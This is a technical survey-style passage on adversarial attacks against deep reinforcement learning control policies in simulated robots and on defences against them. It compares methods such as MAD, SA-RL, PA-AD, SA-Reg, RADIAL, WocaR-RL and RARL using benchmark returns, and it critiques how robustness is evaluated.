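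Here $L$ is a quantity that the attacker wants to increase. The gradient $\nabla_s L$ gives the direction in which $L$ grows for each input number, and the attacker moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. In an Atari game, the policy chooses from a short list of actions, so the attacker can make the best action less likely. Hopper's policy outputs three continuous torques, and lowering the probability of one exact combination achieves nothing, so attacks on MuJoCo tasks need a different $L$. In 2020, Weng and colleagues set out an evaluation framework for continuous control, with separate threat models for false observations and altered actions.

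**Random noise** is the weakest attack and serves as a baseline. It shifts each reading by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and uses no knowledge of the policy.

**The critic-based attack**, which Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a *critic*, a function $Q(s,a)$ learned during training that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. The attacker starts from the true state $s$ and changes the observation in small steps, each of which lowers $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, to find the false observation $\hat{s}$ that triggers the worst action for the true state. Zhang and colleagues corrected the original version, which used $Q(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$ and so estimated the return as if the robot really were in the false state. The corrected attack still depends on the quality of the critic.

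PPO poses a further problem because it learns a value $V(s)$ for each state but not for individual actions. The attacker can look for a false observation with a low $V$, but the policy may still respond to it with a good action. Consistent with this, the critic-based attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah in the 2021 tests.

**The maximal action difference attack (MAD)**, which the 2020 paper introduced, needs no critic. It looks for the false observation that changes the policy's action most. PPO policies usually output an average action $\mu(s)$ with random variation around it, whose size the matrix $\Sigma$ describes, and the attacker maximises

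$$\big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big).$$

Dividing by $\Sigma$ gives more weight to motors that the policy normally controls precisely. The expression is at its minimum when $\hat{s} = s$, and its gradient there is zero, so an attacker who starts at that point and follows the gradient never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the search. MAD's weakness is that a large change in action may not be harmful. For example, a Hopper in mid-air may be able to move its foot quite differently and still land well.

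**Robust Sarsa**, also from the 2020 paper, goes back to the idea of a critic but trains a new one for the attack. The attacker runs the frozen policy and records each step's state, action and reward together with the next state and action (the initials give "Sarsa" its name). The new critic then minimises

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \text{ near } a_i} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2.$$

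The first sum makes the value of an action match the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the next action. The second penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the gradient of $Q$ could have little to do with the real consequences of changing the action. The attacker then uses the new critic as in the critic-based attack.

Robust Sarsa's critic learns from undisturbed runs of the policy, so it estimates future reward as if there will be no further attack. The method therefore finds the action that would do most harm if the robot could recover freely afterwards. The attacker's own equation instead uses $V_{\min}$, the value under continued attack, for the future.

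### Attackers that learn over whole episodes

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues took the equivalence literally and trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The method now goes by the name SA-RL. The attacker is a second neural network, and each round of its training has these steps:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a shift $\Delta$ for every reading.
2. The program clips $s + \Delta$ so that no reading is more than $\epsilon$ from the truth.
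3. The frozen policy acts on the result, and the simulator moves the robot.
4. The attacker receives the negative of the robot's reward.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network. The policy stays as it is.

SA-RL is a black-box attack in the usual sense, since it needs no access to the policy's parameters or gradients, but the attacker must still read the true state and reward at every step and run the policy many times, including through failures. This is easy in MuJoCo. Against a physical robot, the attacker would need either a good simulation and a copy of the policy, or an owner willing to accept repeated crashes.

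An attacker trained on a reward other than the negative of the robot's reward can steer the policy towards a chosen behaviour. The behaviour-targeted attacks tested on Meta-World aim to do this.

SA-RL has to learn one output per reading, which means 11 for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for the version of Ant in these studies. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proposed a smaller learning problem. It treats a policy acting on false observations as equivalent to a different policy acting on true ones, so the attacker can first decide how the robot should behave and then work out which observation produces that behaviour.

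The method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), has two parts. The *director* is a network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the true state and outputs a harmful target action $\hat{a}$, for instance a particular set of torques. The *actor* doesn't learn. It searches the permitted box for the observation that brings the policy's output closest to the target:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\tilde{s}) - \hat{a} \rVert.$$

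The director then receives the negative of the robot's reward, as in SA-RL. The director needs only one output per motor, so it has 3 for Hopper, 6 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 8 for Ant. But the actor needs the policy's gradients, so PA-AD is a white-box attack.

Sun and colleagues prove, for a version of PA-AD with a finite number of states and actions, that the best director together with a perfect actor gives the best possible attack. In theory, SA-RL can also reach the best possible attack. In practice, neither method's trained network is guaranteed to reach its optimum, and PA-AD's actor usually solves its search approximately, with a single step of FGSM. These proofs therefore don't guarantee that the score measured under attack is the policy's true worst case.

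### The same policies under seven conditions

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for undefended PPO policies. The critic-based column comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, and the other columns come from Sun and colleagues. The two papers' average returns agree for every attack that both report.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
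|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Results under random noise are a poor guide to the worst case, even for ranking the tasks. Ant keeps 93% of its return under random noise, more than any other task, but does worst under the PA-AD attack. This may be because its observation has 111 readings. Random errors in that many readings largely cancel out, while an attacker can make them all push the policy in the same direction.

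The Hopper row shows why a score under attack is only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case score. Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack in the 2020 paper, reduced the policy's score to 794. Within about two years, two newer methods reduced the same policy's score to 636 and then 160 with the same attack budget. The newer attacks also lowered the scores of policies trained to resist the older ones, which makes it very difficult to measure how well a defence works.

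A return of 160 is far below the 1,000 that a Hopper collects for standing still through a full episode. Unless it drifted backwards, the robot stayed up for at most 160 steps on average, or about 1.3 seconds. Under SA-RL, the return of 636 has a standard deviation of only 9 across the 50 episodes, so the attacker had probably learned to cause the same fall nearly every time.

The negative scores are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which SA-RL makes HalfCheetah and Ant travel in the wrong direction, while Robust Sarsa only stops them. A negative return doesn't necessarily mean backward movement, because the effort penalty could lower the return to −3,000 for an Ant that thrashes on the spot, and to −600 for a HalfCheetah. PA-AD's −356 is therefore compatible with a HalfCheetah that stays in place, although SA-RL's −660 implies at least some backward movement.

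PA-AD has its largest advantage over SA-RL on Ant, as expected from its smaller learning problem, but SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah by about 300 points. Sun and colleagues claim in their abstract that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, which overstates their results. A careful test would run both attacks and keep the policy's lower score on each task.

The exact scores have limited reliability because each row of the table appears to describe a single policy. For its comparison of defences, the 2021 paper trained 21 policies with each method, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. The undefended scores in that comparison match those in the table. The published standard deviations would therefore show how much one policy's score varies between episodes, but not how much a newly trained policy would differ from it.

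The amount of searching also differs between attacks. For Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues tried many settings and reported the lowest return, and the complete set of attacks on one policy included hundreds of separate adversaries. Random noise has no settings to search. Some of the gap between the columns may therefore come from the extra search, though search alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as Ant's.

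Random noise is the simplest attack, but its results can differ between papers. The 2020 paper reports the same clean return for Hopper as the other paper, 3,167, but a return of 2,915 under random noise, where the other reports 2,101. With 50 episodes per test, a gap of about 800 is too large to be chance, so the noise or some other part of the set-up must have changed.

The 2020 paper also includes Humanoid, which the later tables leave out. The undefended policy scored 5,271 without an attack, 1,036 under Robust Sarsa, and 884 when Zhang and colleagues combined Robust Sarsa with MAD. If the older version of the task gave the same bonus of 5 per step as the current one, the clean score is hardly more than the 5,000 for standing upright for a full episode, and the robot fell within about 180 steps under the combined attack. The policy scored 5,648 under random noise, slightly more than without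 an attack, but this is probably chance because the clean return had a standard deviation of more than 1,000.

### Which readings are worth falsifying

All of these attacks are allowed to shift every reading by the full $\epsilon$. More recent work by a different group, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), examines which readings matter. Their paper, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. Spreading the perturbation evenly over all readings made the robot stray a little, but it still reached the goal. Concentrating the same total perturbation on what the robot senses in front of it made the robot run into hazards, and it never reached the goal.

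Their attack, STAR, learns such a concentration. A neural network outputs a mask $M(s)$, which marks each reading as critical (1) or redundant (0) in the present state. The false observation is

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \,\big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1 - M(s))\big] \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_s L),$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the multiplication applies to each reading separately. With $\beta = 0.9$, critical readings move by 90% of $\epsilon$ and redundant ones by 10%. The direction of each shift comes from the policy's gradient, as in FGSM, while reinforcement learning trains the mask over whole episodes. The training objective combines a low return for the robot with two entropy terms, which Zhang and colleagues derive from the aim of driving the robot into a wider range of unfamiliar states.

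How much a mask helps the attacker depends on the threat model. If the only rule is that no reading may move by more than $\epsilon$, a mask gives the attacker no new options, because SA-RL can already leave a reading unchanged. A mask can help if the limit applies to the total size of the perturbation, as in the experiment with the wheeled robot, or if someone is checking the sensors for anomalies, since fewer readings then look suspicious. The case with anomaly checks is closer to a real attack than the standard MuJoCo test, which has no detector and no penalty for perturbations within the $\epsilon$ limit.

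Zhang and colleagues tested STAR in the RaiSim physics simulator rather than MuJoCo, on two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each robot had 34 readings and 12 joints to control, and an episode lasted at most four seconds. On Aliengo with $\epsilon = 0.025$, random noise lowered the reward per step by 1.5%, FGSM by 13%, and a variant of FGSM with 20 smaller steps by 28%. Zhang and colleagues report that STAR outperformed the attacks they compared it with.

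Those attacks were random noise and eight gradient methods from image classification, none of which plans over an episode. SA-RL and PA-AD were not among them, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing the right readings from the benefit of learning over time, which the MuJoCo results had already shown to be large. The undefended controller may also have been unstable. Zhang and colleagues define the fall rate as falls divided by control steps and report 0.464% for Aliengo without an attack. Taken literally, that is one fall every 215 steps in episodes of up to 400, so most episodes would have ended in a fall.

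## How much do defences gain, and how is the gain measured?

Researchers defend policies on the walking tasks mainly by adding a penalty to the training objective, so that the policy reacts less to small changes in its observations, or by letting an attacker falsify the observations during training. Both approaches can raise scores under attack by thousands of points. The measured gain depends on which attacks the researchers run and how they choose the policies they report. Hopper remains hard to defend. In a 2026 test with 2,328 attackers per defence, the best of eight methods scored 1,487 under attack, not far above the 1,000 for standing still.

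### Penalties on a policy that reacts too much

An attack on the observations works only if the policy responds to the false readings. Zhang and colleagues built their 2020 defence, SA-Reg, on this fact. SA-Reg adds a penalty to $L_{\text{PPO}}$, the quantity that PPO minimises in ordinary training:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big).$$

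As in the MAD attack, $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ describes the random variation around it. For every state in the training data, the program searches for the false observation that would change the action most, and penalises the policy for that change. The penalty is zero if the policy outputs the same torques for every observation in the permitted box. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues tried six values between 0.003 and 1.

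The largest change that an attacker can cause in a policy's action is easy to compute exactly only if the policy is linear. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues either searched for it with noisy gradient steps or used *convex relaxation*, which computes lower and upper limits on each layer's output from those of the layer before. The resulting range contains every action the attacker can cause, but is usually wider than the true range. Training that shrinks this range also limits the true change.

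SA-Reg charges for any change of action, harmful or not. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which takes the quality of the action into account. It uses the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, an estimate of how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Without the cap that PPO puts on the size of each update, its loss is

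$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\, A(s,a)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the update. RADIAL computes this loss a second time for a pessimistic policy $\hat{\pi}$. If the advantage is positive, $\hat{\pi}(a|s)$ is the lowest probability that the attacker could give the action, and if it is negative, the highest. The training loss is a weighted average of the two:

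$$L_{\text{RADIAL}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{PPO}}(\hat{\pi}).$$

The policy therefore gets credit for a good action only at the probability it would still give that action under attack. Switching between two equally ordinary actions incurs almost no penalty, because both have an advantage near zero.

Neither method accounts for the effects of a false reading beyond the current step. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. On that route, even a tiny change of action can be fatal. A policy that takes the other route is safer, although its network may be just as sensitive to false readings.

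Their method, WocaR-RL, trains an additional critic $Q_{\min}$ to estimate the return under continued attack. The critic's target at each step is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})} Q_{\min}(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions that an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ could cause in state $s$. The attack in this formula is hypothetical, so the critic can learn from ordinary training data without a real attacker or extra episodes. Convex relaxation makes $\mathcal{A}(s)$ somewhat too large, which pushes the estimate below the true worst case.

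The policy's loss then has two additions to the ordinary one. The first rewards actions with a high $Q_{\min}$. The other is SA-Reg's penalty, multiplied in each state by

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference in expected return between the best and the worst action. Near the bomb this difference is large, so a change of action there costs more than it would on open ground.

### Training against an attacker

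The more obvious defence is to show the policy false observations while it learns, but the simplest form of this fails badly on the walking tasks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained policies under a critic-based attack. When tested without an attack, the Hopper policies had an average return of 174 if the attack had been active in half of the training steps and 6 if it had been active in all of them, compared with 3,167 after ordinary training. The Walker2d and Humanoid policies also failed to learn.

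Zhang and colleagues returned to the idea in 2021 with a stronger attacker and a better schedule. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), aims at the policy that does best against its own worst attacker:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h(s_t)).$$

Training alternates between the policy and the attacker. First, the attacker is frozen while the policy learns from episodes with false observations. Then the policy is frozen while the attacker learns to lower the policy's return, as in SA-RL. PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, alternates in the same way but uses the PA-AD attacker.

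Memory may help because, against a fixed attacker, the policy no longer sees the full state, and its best action then usually depends on earlier observations. If Hopper's reported height suddenly jumps, for example, a policy with memory can compare it with previous readings. Zhang and colleagues found that recurrent policies, which carry information from step to step, could be more robust than policies without memory. They got their best results by combining ATLA with a smoothness penalty.

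Liang and colleagues say that training two networks against each other takes about double the samples and computation. They report that WocaR-RL kept 20% more return than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack, with about half the samples and half the time. The PA-ATLA walker had learned to jump on one leg, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to its training attacker, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body. A strange gait is weak evidence of overfitting, since ordinary training also produces strange gaits.

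Defences also face a limit that no training method can remove. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best in every state. The 2020 paper proves that under the strongest attack such a policy may not exist, because doing better from one state can require doing worse from another.

### The gain changes with the attack

The 2020 results for SA-Reg show how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for the version with convex relaxation.

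| Task | Policy | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | undefended | 3,167 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,443 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | undefended | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 927 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,343 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | undefended | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |
| Humanoid | SA-Reg | 6,401 | 6,208 | 6,380 | 4,690 |

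On Hopper, the defence adds about 1,900 points under MAD but only 490 under the combined attack. SA-Reg's penalty contains the same expression that MAD maximises, so the policy has trained against exactly this attack. On Walker2d, MAD hardly hurts either the defended or the undefended policy, so the defence seems to add little, but it adds 1,150 points under the stronger combined attack.

A policy's score under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case score. The measured gain from a defence is the difference between two such limits, so it can be above or below the true gain, and a stronger attack can raise or lower it. The only remedy is to attack both the defended and undefended policies as hard as possible.

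The defended Humanoid policy scored 4,690 under attack, which is below the 5,000 for standing upright, so it is unclear how well the robot still walked. The version of SA-Reg with noisy gradient steps scored 6,074 under attack, which requires forward movement. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the PPO policies at least 15 times per task, and most of the defended ones did better under attack than the undefended ones, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in a single training run.

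Learned attackers later lowered the scores of defended policies further. The clearest numbers come from tests by Liang and colleagues on an Atari game, BankHeist. A policy defended with SA-Reg scored 1,245 without an attack, 1,176 under a ten-step gradient attack, and 489 under PA-AD, a learned attack. RADIAL's score fell from 1,176 under the gradient attack to 508 under PA-AD, and WocaR-RL's fell from 1,214 to 754.

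Oikarinen and colleagues recall that better attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers, all from prestigious conferences. The usual lesson is to test a defence with an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with that defence in mind. A learned attacker such as SA-RL is adaptive if the researcher retrains it on each defended policy, but not if it was trained only on the undefended one.

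A recent defence that filters the observations shows the problem. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, leave the trained policy as it is and pass each observation through three filters:

- one adds a little random noise;
- one is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal observations;
- one keeps only the directions in which normal observations vary most.

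The ensemble defence gives the policy the average of three filters' results. It was tested on a simulated motorway rather than in MuJoCo. The average reward was 30.6 without an attack and 5.9 under FGSM. Any single filter raised the reward under attack to between 6.6 and 7.2. The ensemble raised it to 18.4 and reduced the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09.

The improvement is large, but Mohan and colleagues compute the attack from the policy alone, ignoring the filters. An attacker who knew about them could calculate the gradient through the autoencoder and the projection, and average over the noise. Until someone tests that attack, the 18.4 shows only how the ensemble performs against an uninformed attacker who uses a single gradient step. It also doesn't show how such filters would perform on Hopper or Walker2d.

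### A common bound for the penalty methods

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to explain why SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL work better in combination. They start from a bound on the discounted return that a policy loses under the best attack:

$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{att}}(\pi) \le \alpha \bar{D}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2 \max |R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

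Here $J_{\text{att}}(\pi)$ is the return under that attack, and $\max|R|$ is the largest possible absolute reward. The 2020 bound also uses $D$, the distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. $\bar{D}$ is the average of $D$ over the states that the policy normally visits.

The bound corrects an error in the 2020 version, which omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. The correction raises the constant by only 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Replacing the worst state with an average over visited states matters more, because SA-Reg minimises that average in practice.

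The bound is still very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest reward of 10,

$$\alpha = \frac{2 \times 10}{0.01^2} = 200{,}000.$$

No attack can lower the score by more than 2,000 here, so this bound, like the previous one, is informative only if $\bar{D}$ is below 0.01. For a robot with one motor, the false observations must then shift the average torque by less than about 2.5% of the random variation that the policy adds. Andam and colleagues also switch this random variation off for their final tests. Without it, any change of action gives the maximum, $D = 1$, so the bound gives no guarantee about the scores they report.

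The bound for RADIAL adds a term for the quality of the attacked actions:

$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{att}}(\pi) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s, a_{\text{att}})\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}.$$

The advantage term is the harm that the attacked actions $a_{\text{att}}$ would do in the states the robot normally visits. The $\bar{D}$ term accounts for the attack driving the robot into other states. RADIAL alone reduces only the advantage term, which is a reasonable argument for adding SA-Reg's penalty.

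The corresponding argument for WocaR-RL is much weaker. Its bound is

$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{att}}(\pi) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{att}}(s,a)\big] + 2\alpha\bar{D},$$

where $A_{\text{att}}$ is the advantage under continued attack. By a standard identity, which the paper's own appendix uses, the first term on the right equals minus the loss on the left. The inequality then says that the loss is at most $2\alpha\bar{D}$ minus the loss, which is SA-Reg's bound rearranged. It can't explain why the two methods work well together, so the case for combining them rests on experiments.

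### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The penalty's weight usually comes from a search: the researcher trains policies with several weights and keeps the best. Andam and colleagues instead state how large a loss under attack they will tolerate, as a share $\eta$ of the clean return, and let the weight $\lambda$ follow from it. After each batch of episodes,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \nu\,(\alpha\bar{D} - \eta\,|J(\pi)|)\big),$$

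where $\nu$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the estimated loss is above the tolerance and falls once it is below. They call the resulting methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the formula above, and RaC-Radial replaces $\alpha\bar{D}$ with RADIAL's bound. RaC-Mono is related to WocaR-RL and instead requires that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next.

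The large constants would normally outweigh the ordinary training signal. To prevent this, Andam and colleagues use the largest reward in the current batch instead of the largest possible one, and rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before applying $\lambda$.

The loss under attack can exceed the tolerance. On Hopper, RaC-Radial trained with a 20% tolerance lost 43% of its return under the strongest attack. Because $\alpha$ is so large, $\eta = 20\%$ limits $\bar{D}$ to at most 0.001, even for a policy with the highest possible return. A policy may exceed that limit for much of training, and the weight then climbs towards a cap. The method also still needs tuning, and Andam and colleagues tried several values for the tolerance, the step size and the cap.

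### Testing with 2,328 attackers

The evaluation is the strongest part of Andam and colleagues' paper. They compared eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and attacked each method on each task with three kinds of learned attacker: 432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD, each with different settings. They trained new attackers for each defended policy and tested each attack for 50 episodes on each of 20 random seeds. Attacking one method on one task took about 1,382 processor hours, while training a policy took two to three hours of elapsed time.

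The table gives the return without an attack ("clean") and the lowest return across the three kinds of attack ("attacked"). The perturbation budgets are the same as in the earlier tests on these tasks. "SA" stands for SA-Reg's penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah clean | HalfCheetah attacked | Hopper clean | Hopper attacked | Walker2d clean | Walker2d attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
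| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL without SA | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 | 4,434 | 1,603 |

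Adding SA-Reg's penalty raised the scores of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL under attack on every task. The gain of about 4,500 for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah is measured against a version without a smoothness penalty, which the original method of Liang and colleagues includes. The gain is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the collapse of the version without the penalty doesn't show that the published method fails.

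On each of the three tasks, an RaC method has the highest score under attack. Its lead over the best older combination is 188 points on HalfCheetah, 336 on Hopper and 200 on Walker2d, far less than its lead of thousands over some of the single methods. The best variant also differs by task. RaC-Radial is best on Hopper and Walker2d but scores almost 900 points below RADIAL + SA on HalfCheetah.

SA-Reg's 401 on Walker2d is the most surprising entry. In 2020, two versions of the same method scored 2,076 and 2,468 on this task under the strongest attack then available. The many new attackers probably account for part of the drop, but the policies differ too. Andam and colleagues searched penalty weights only up to 0.1, whereas the 2020 search went up to 1, although the two programs may scale the penalty differently. They also selected policies by clean score first, which favours a weak penalty.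 SA-Reg's high clean return of 6,129 is consistent with a weak penalty. If the penalty was too weak, part of RaC-SA's 3,465-point lead comes from poor tuning of SA-Reg.

RADIAL may also be at a disadvantage because all methods trained for two million steps. Liang and colleagues found that RADIAL needed about twice as many steps as WocaR-RL to converge on these tasks.

After selecting policies by clean score, Andam and colleagues discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the policy with the best score under attack. Each row is therefore the best result of a search, so a user who trains one policy with the same method should expect a lower score. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported the median of many training runs, which better indicates what that user would get.

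The averages may also leave out falls. Andam and colleagues report the *interquartile mean*, which excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results. If they calculate it over episodes, as their description suggests, a policy could fall immediately in a fifth of its episodes with little effect on the reported score. RaC-Radial's return on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa is 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002, a spread that such falls could produce.

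The comparison includes no undefended policy, so the table shows how the defences rank but not how much each gains over ordinary training. Undefended scores from earlier studies can't fill this gap, because they come from different policies and a different set of attackers. Andam and colleagues also limited the study to penalty methods, which excluded ATLA and PA-ATLA, so the study doesn't show whether penalty methods work better than those two.

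### What a defence costs without an attack

A defence often lowers the clean return, because a policy that reacts less to small changes in its readings also reacts less when those changes are real. On Hopper, SA-Reg alone has the highest clean return in the table, 3,555, and RaC-Radial has the highest attacked return, 1,487. RaC-Radial's return is 938 points lower than SA-Reg's without an attack and 359 points higher under attack.

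Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of episodes is under attack, the expected return is

$$(1-p) \times \text{clean} + p \times \text{attacked}.$$

On Hopper, RaC-Radial has the higher expected return only if attacks affect more than 72% of episodes. On Walker2d, the break-even point for the same two methods is 11%, because RaC-Radial scores 544 points lower without attacks and 4,243 points higher under attack. The calculation favours the defence because it assumes that the attacker is always as strong as the strongest one tested. It also leaves out the damage from a fall, which could make a defence worthwhile even if attacks are much rarer.

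Greater robustness doesn't always lower the clean return. RADIAL + SA beats RADIAL on both clean return and return under attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and SA-Reg raised the clean return on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,401 in 2020. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can help training on a task with so many readings. Each method also has a setting that shifts the balance between the two scores, such as the weight of the worst-case term in WocaR-RL, so a single pair of scores shows only one of the balances a method can reach.

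The percentage of return that a policy keeps under attack is a poor substitute for its returns with and without the attack. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL keeps 99%, more than any other method in the table, and RADIAL + SA keeps 88%. But RADIAL + SA earns a higher return both without an attack (5,272 vs 4,054) and under one (4,614 vs 4,028).

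## How are attacks through forces, physics and opponents tested?

An attacker can interfere with the robot's body or surroundings without tampering with the policy's observations. In MuJoCo, researchers have trained attackers that push the robot, alter its motor commands or control a second robot that plays against it. They have also tested policies on robots with a different weight or grip. In one simulated game, an attacking humanoid won 86% of the time without standing up or touching its opponent.

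### Forces on the body

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted policies that survive the mismatch between a simulator and a real robot. They start from the observation that many such mismatches act like an extra force. For example, if a Hopper's torso is heavier than in training by $\Delta m$, the body moves as if the original torso were subject to an additional force

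$$F = \Delta m\,(g - a),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $a$ the torso's own acceleration. One extra kilogram pulls down with about 10 newtons while the torso moves steadily. A policy that withstands every force up to some limit should therefore also withstand modelling errors that amount to such a force.

Nobody can try every force, so Pinto and colleagues train an attacker to find the harmful ones. At each step, the policy $\mu$ chooses torques $a^1$ and the attacker $\nu$ chooses forces $a^2$. The simulator applies both, and the attacker receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two play the game

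$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right].$$

Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in the later ATLA defence against false observations. When the adversary applies forces, however, the policy still receives the true state and can react to a push.

The table shows where each attacker pushes and the returns of the best policies without an attack. The baseline, TRPO, is a training algorithm that preceded PPO. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole.

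| Task | Attacker pushes on | Numbers the attacker sets | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 6 | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 3 | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | foot | 2 | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 4 | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method, RARL, outperforms the baseline even without an attacker. RARL's best policy did so on only two of the five tasks, but its average over the 50 policies trained per task was higher than the baseline's on all four locomotion tasks. Pinto and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk, so a method that makes success more likely is useful even if its best policy is no better.

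"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) tested each policy under attack by freezing it and training a new attacker against it. The RARL policies did better, but they had trained against similar attackers, so this test favours them.

The attackers' strategies make physical sense. When the Hopper is in the air, the attacker pushes its foot horizontally against the motion. When the foot is on the ground, the attacker pushes it upward, which reduces its grip. On the pendulum, if the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the attacker pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up further to keep the pole balanced, whereas it could counter a push from the front by slowing down.

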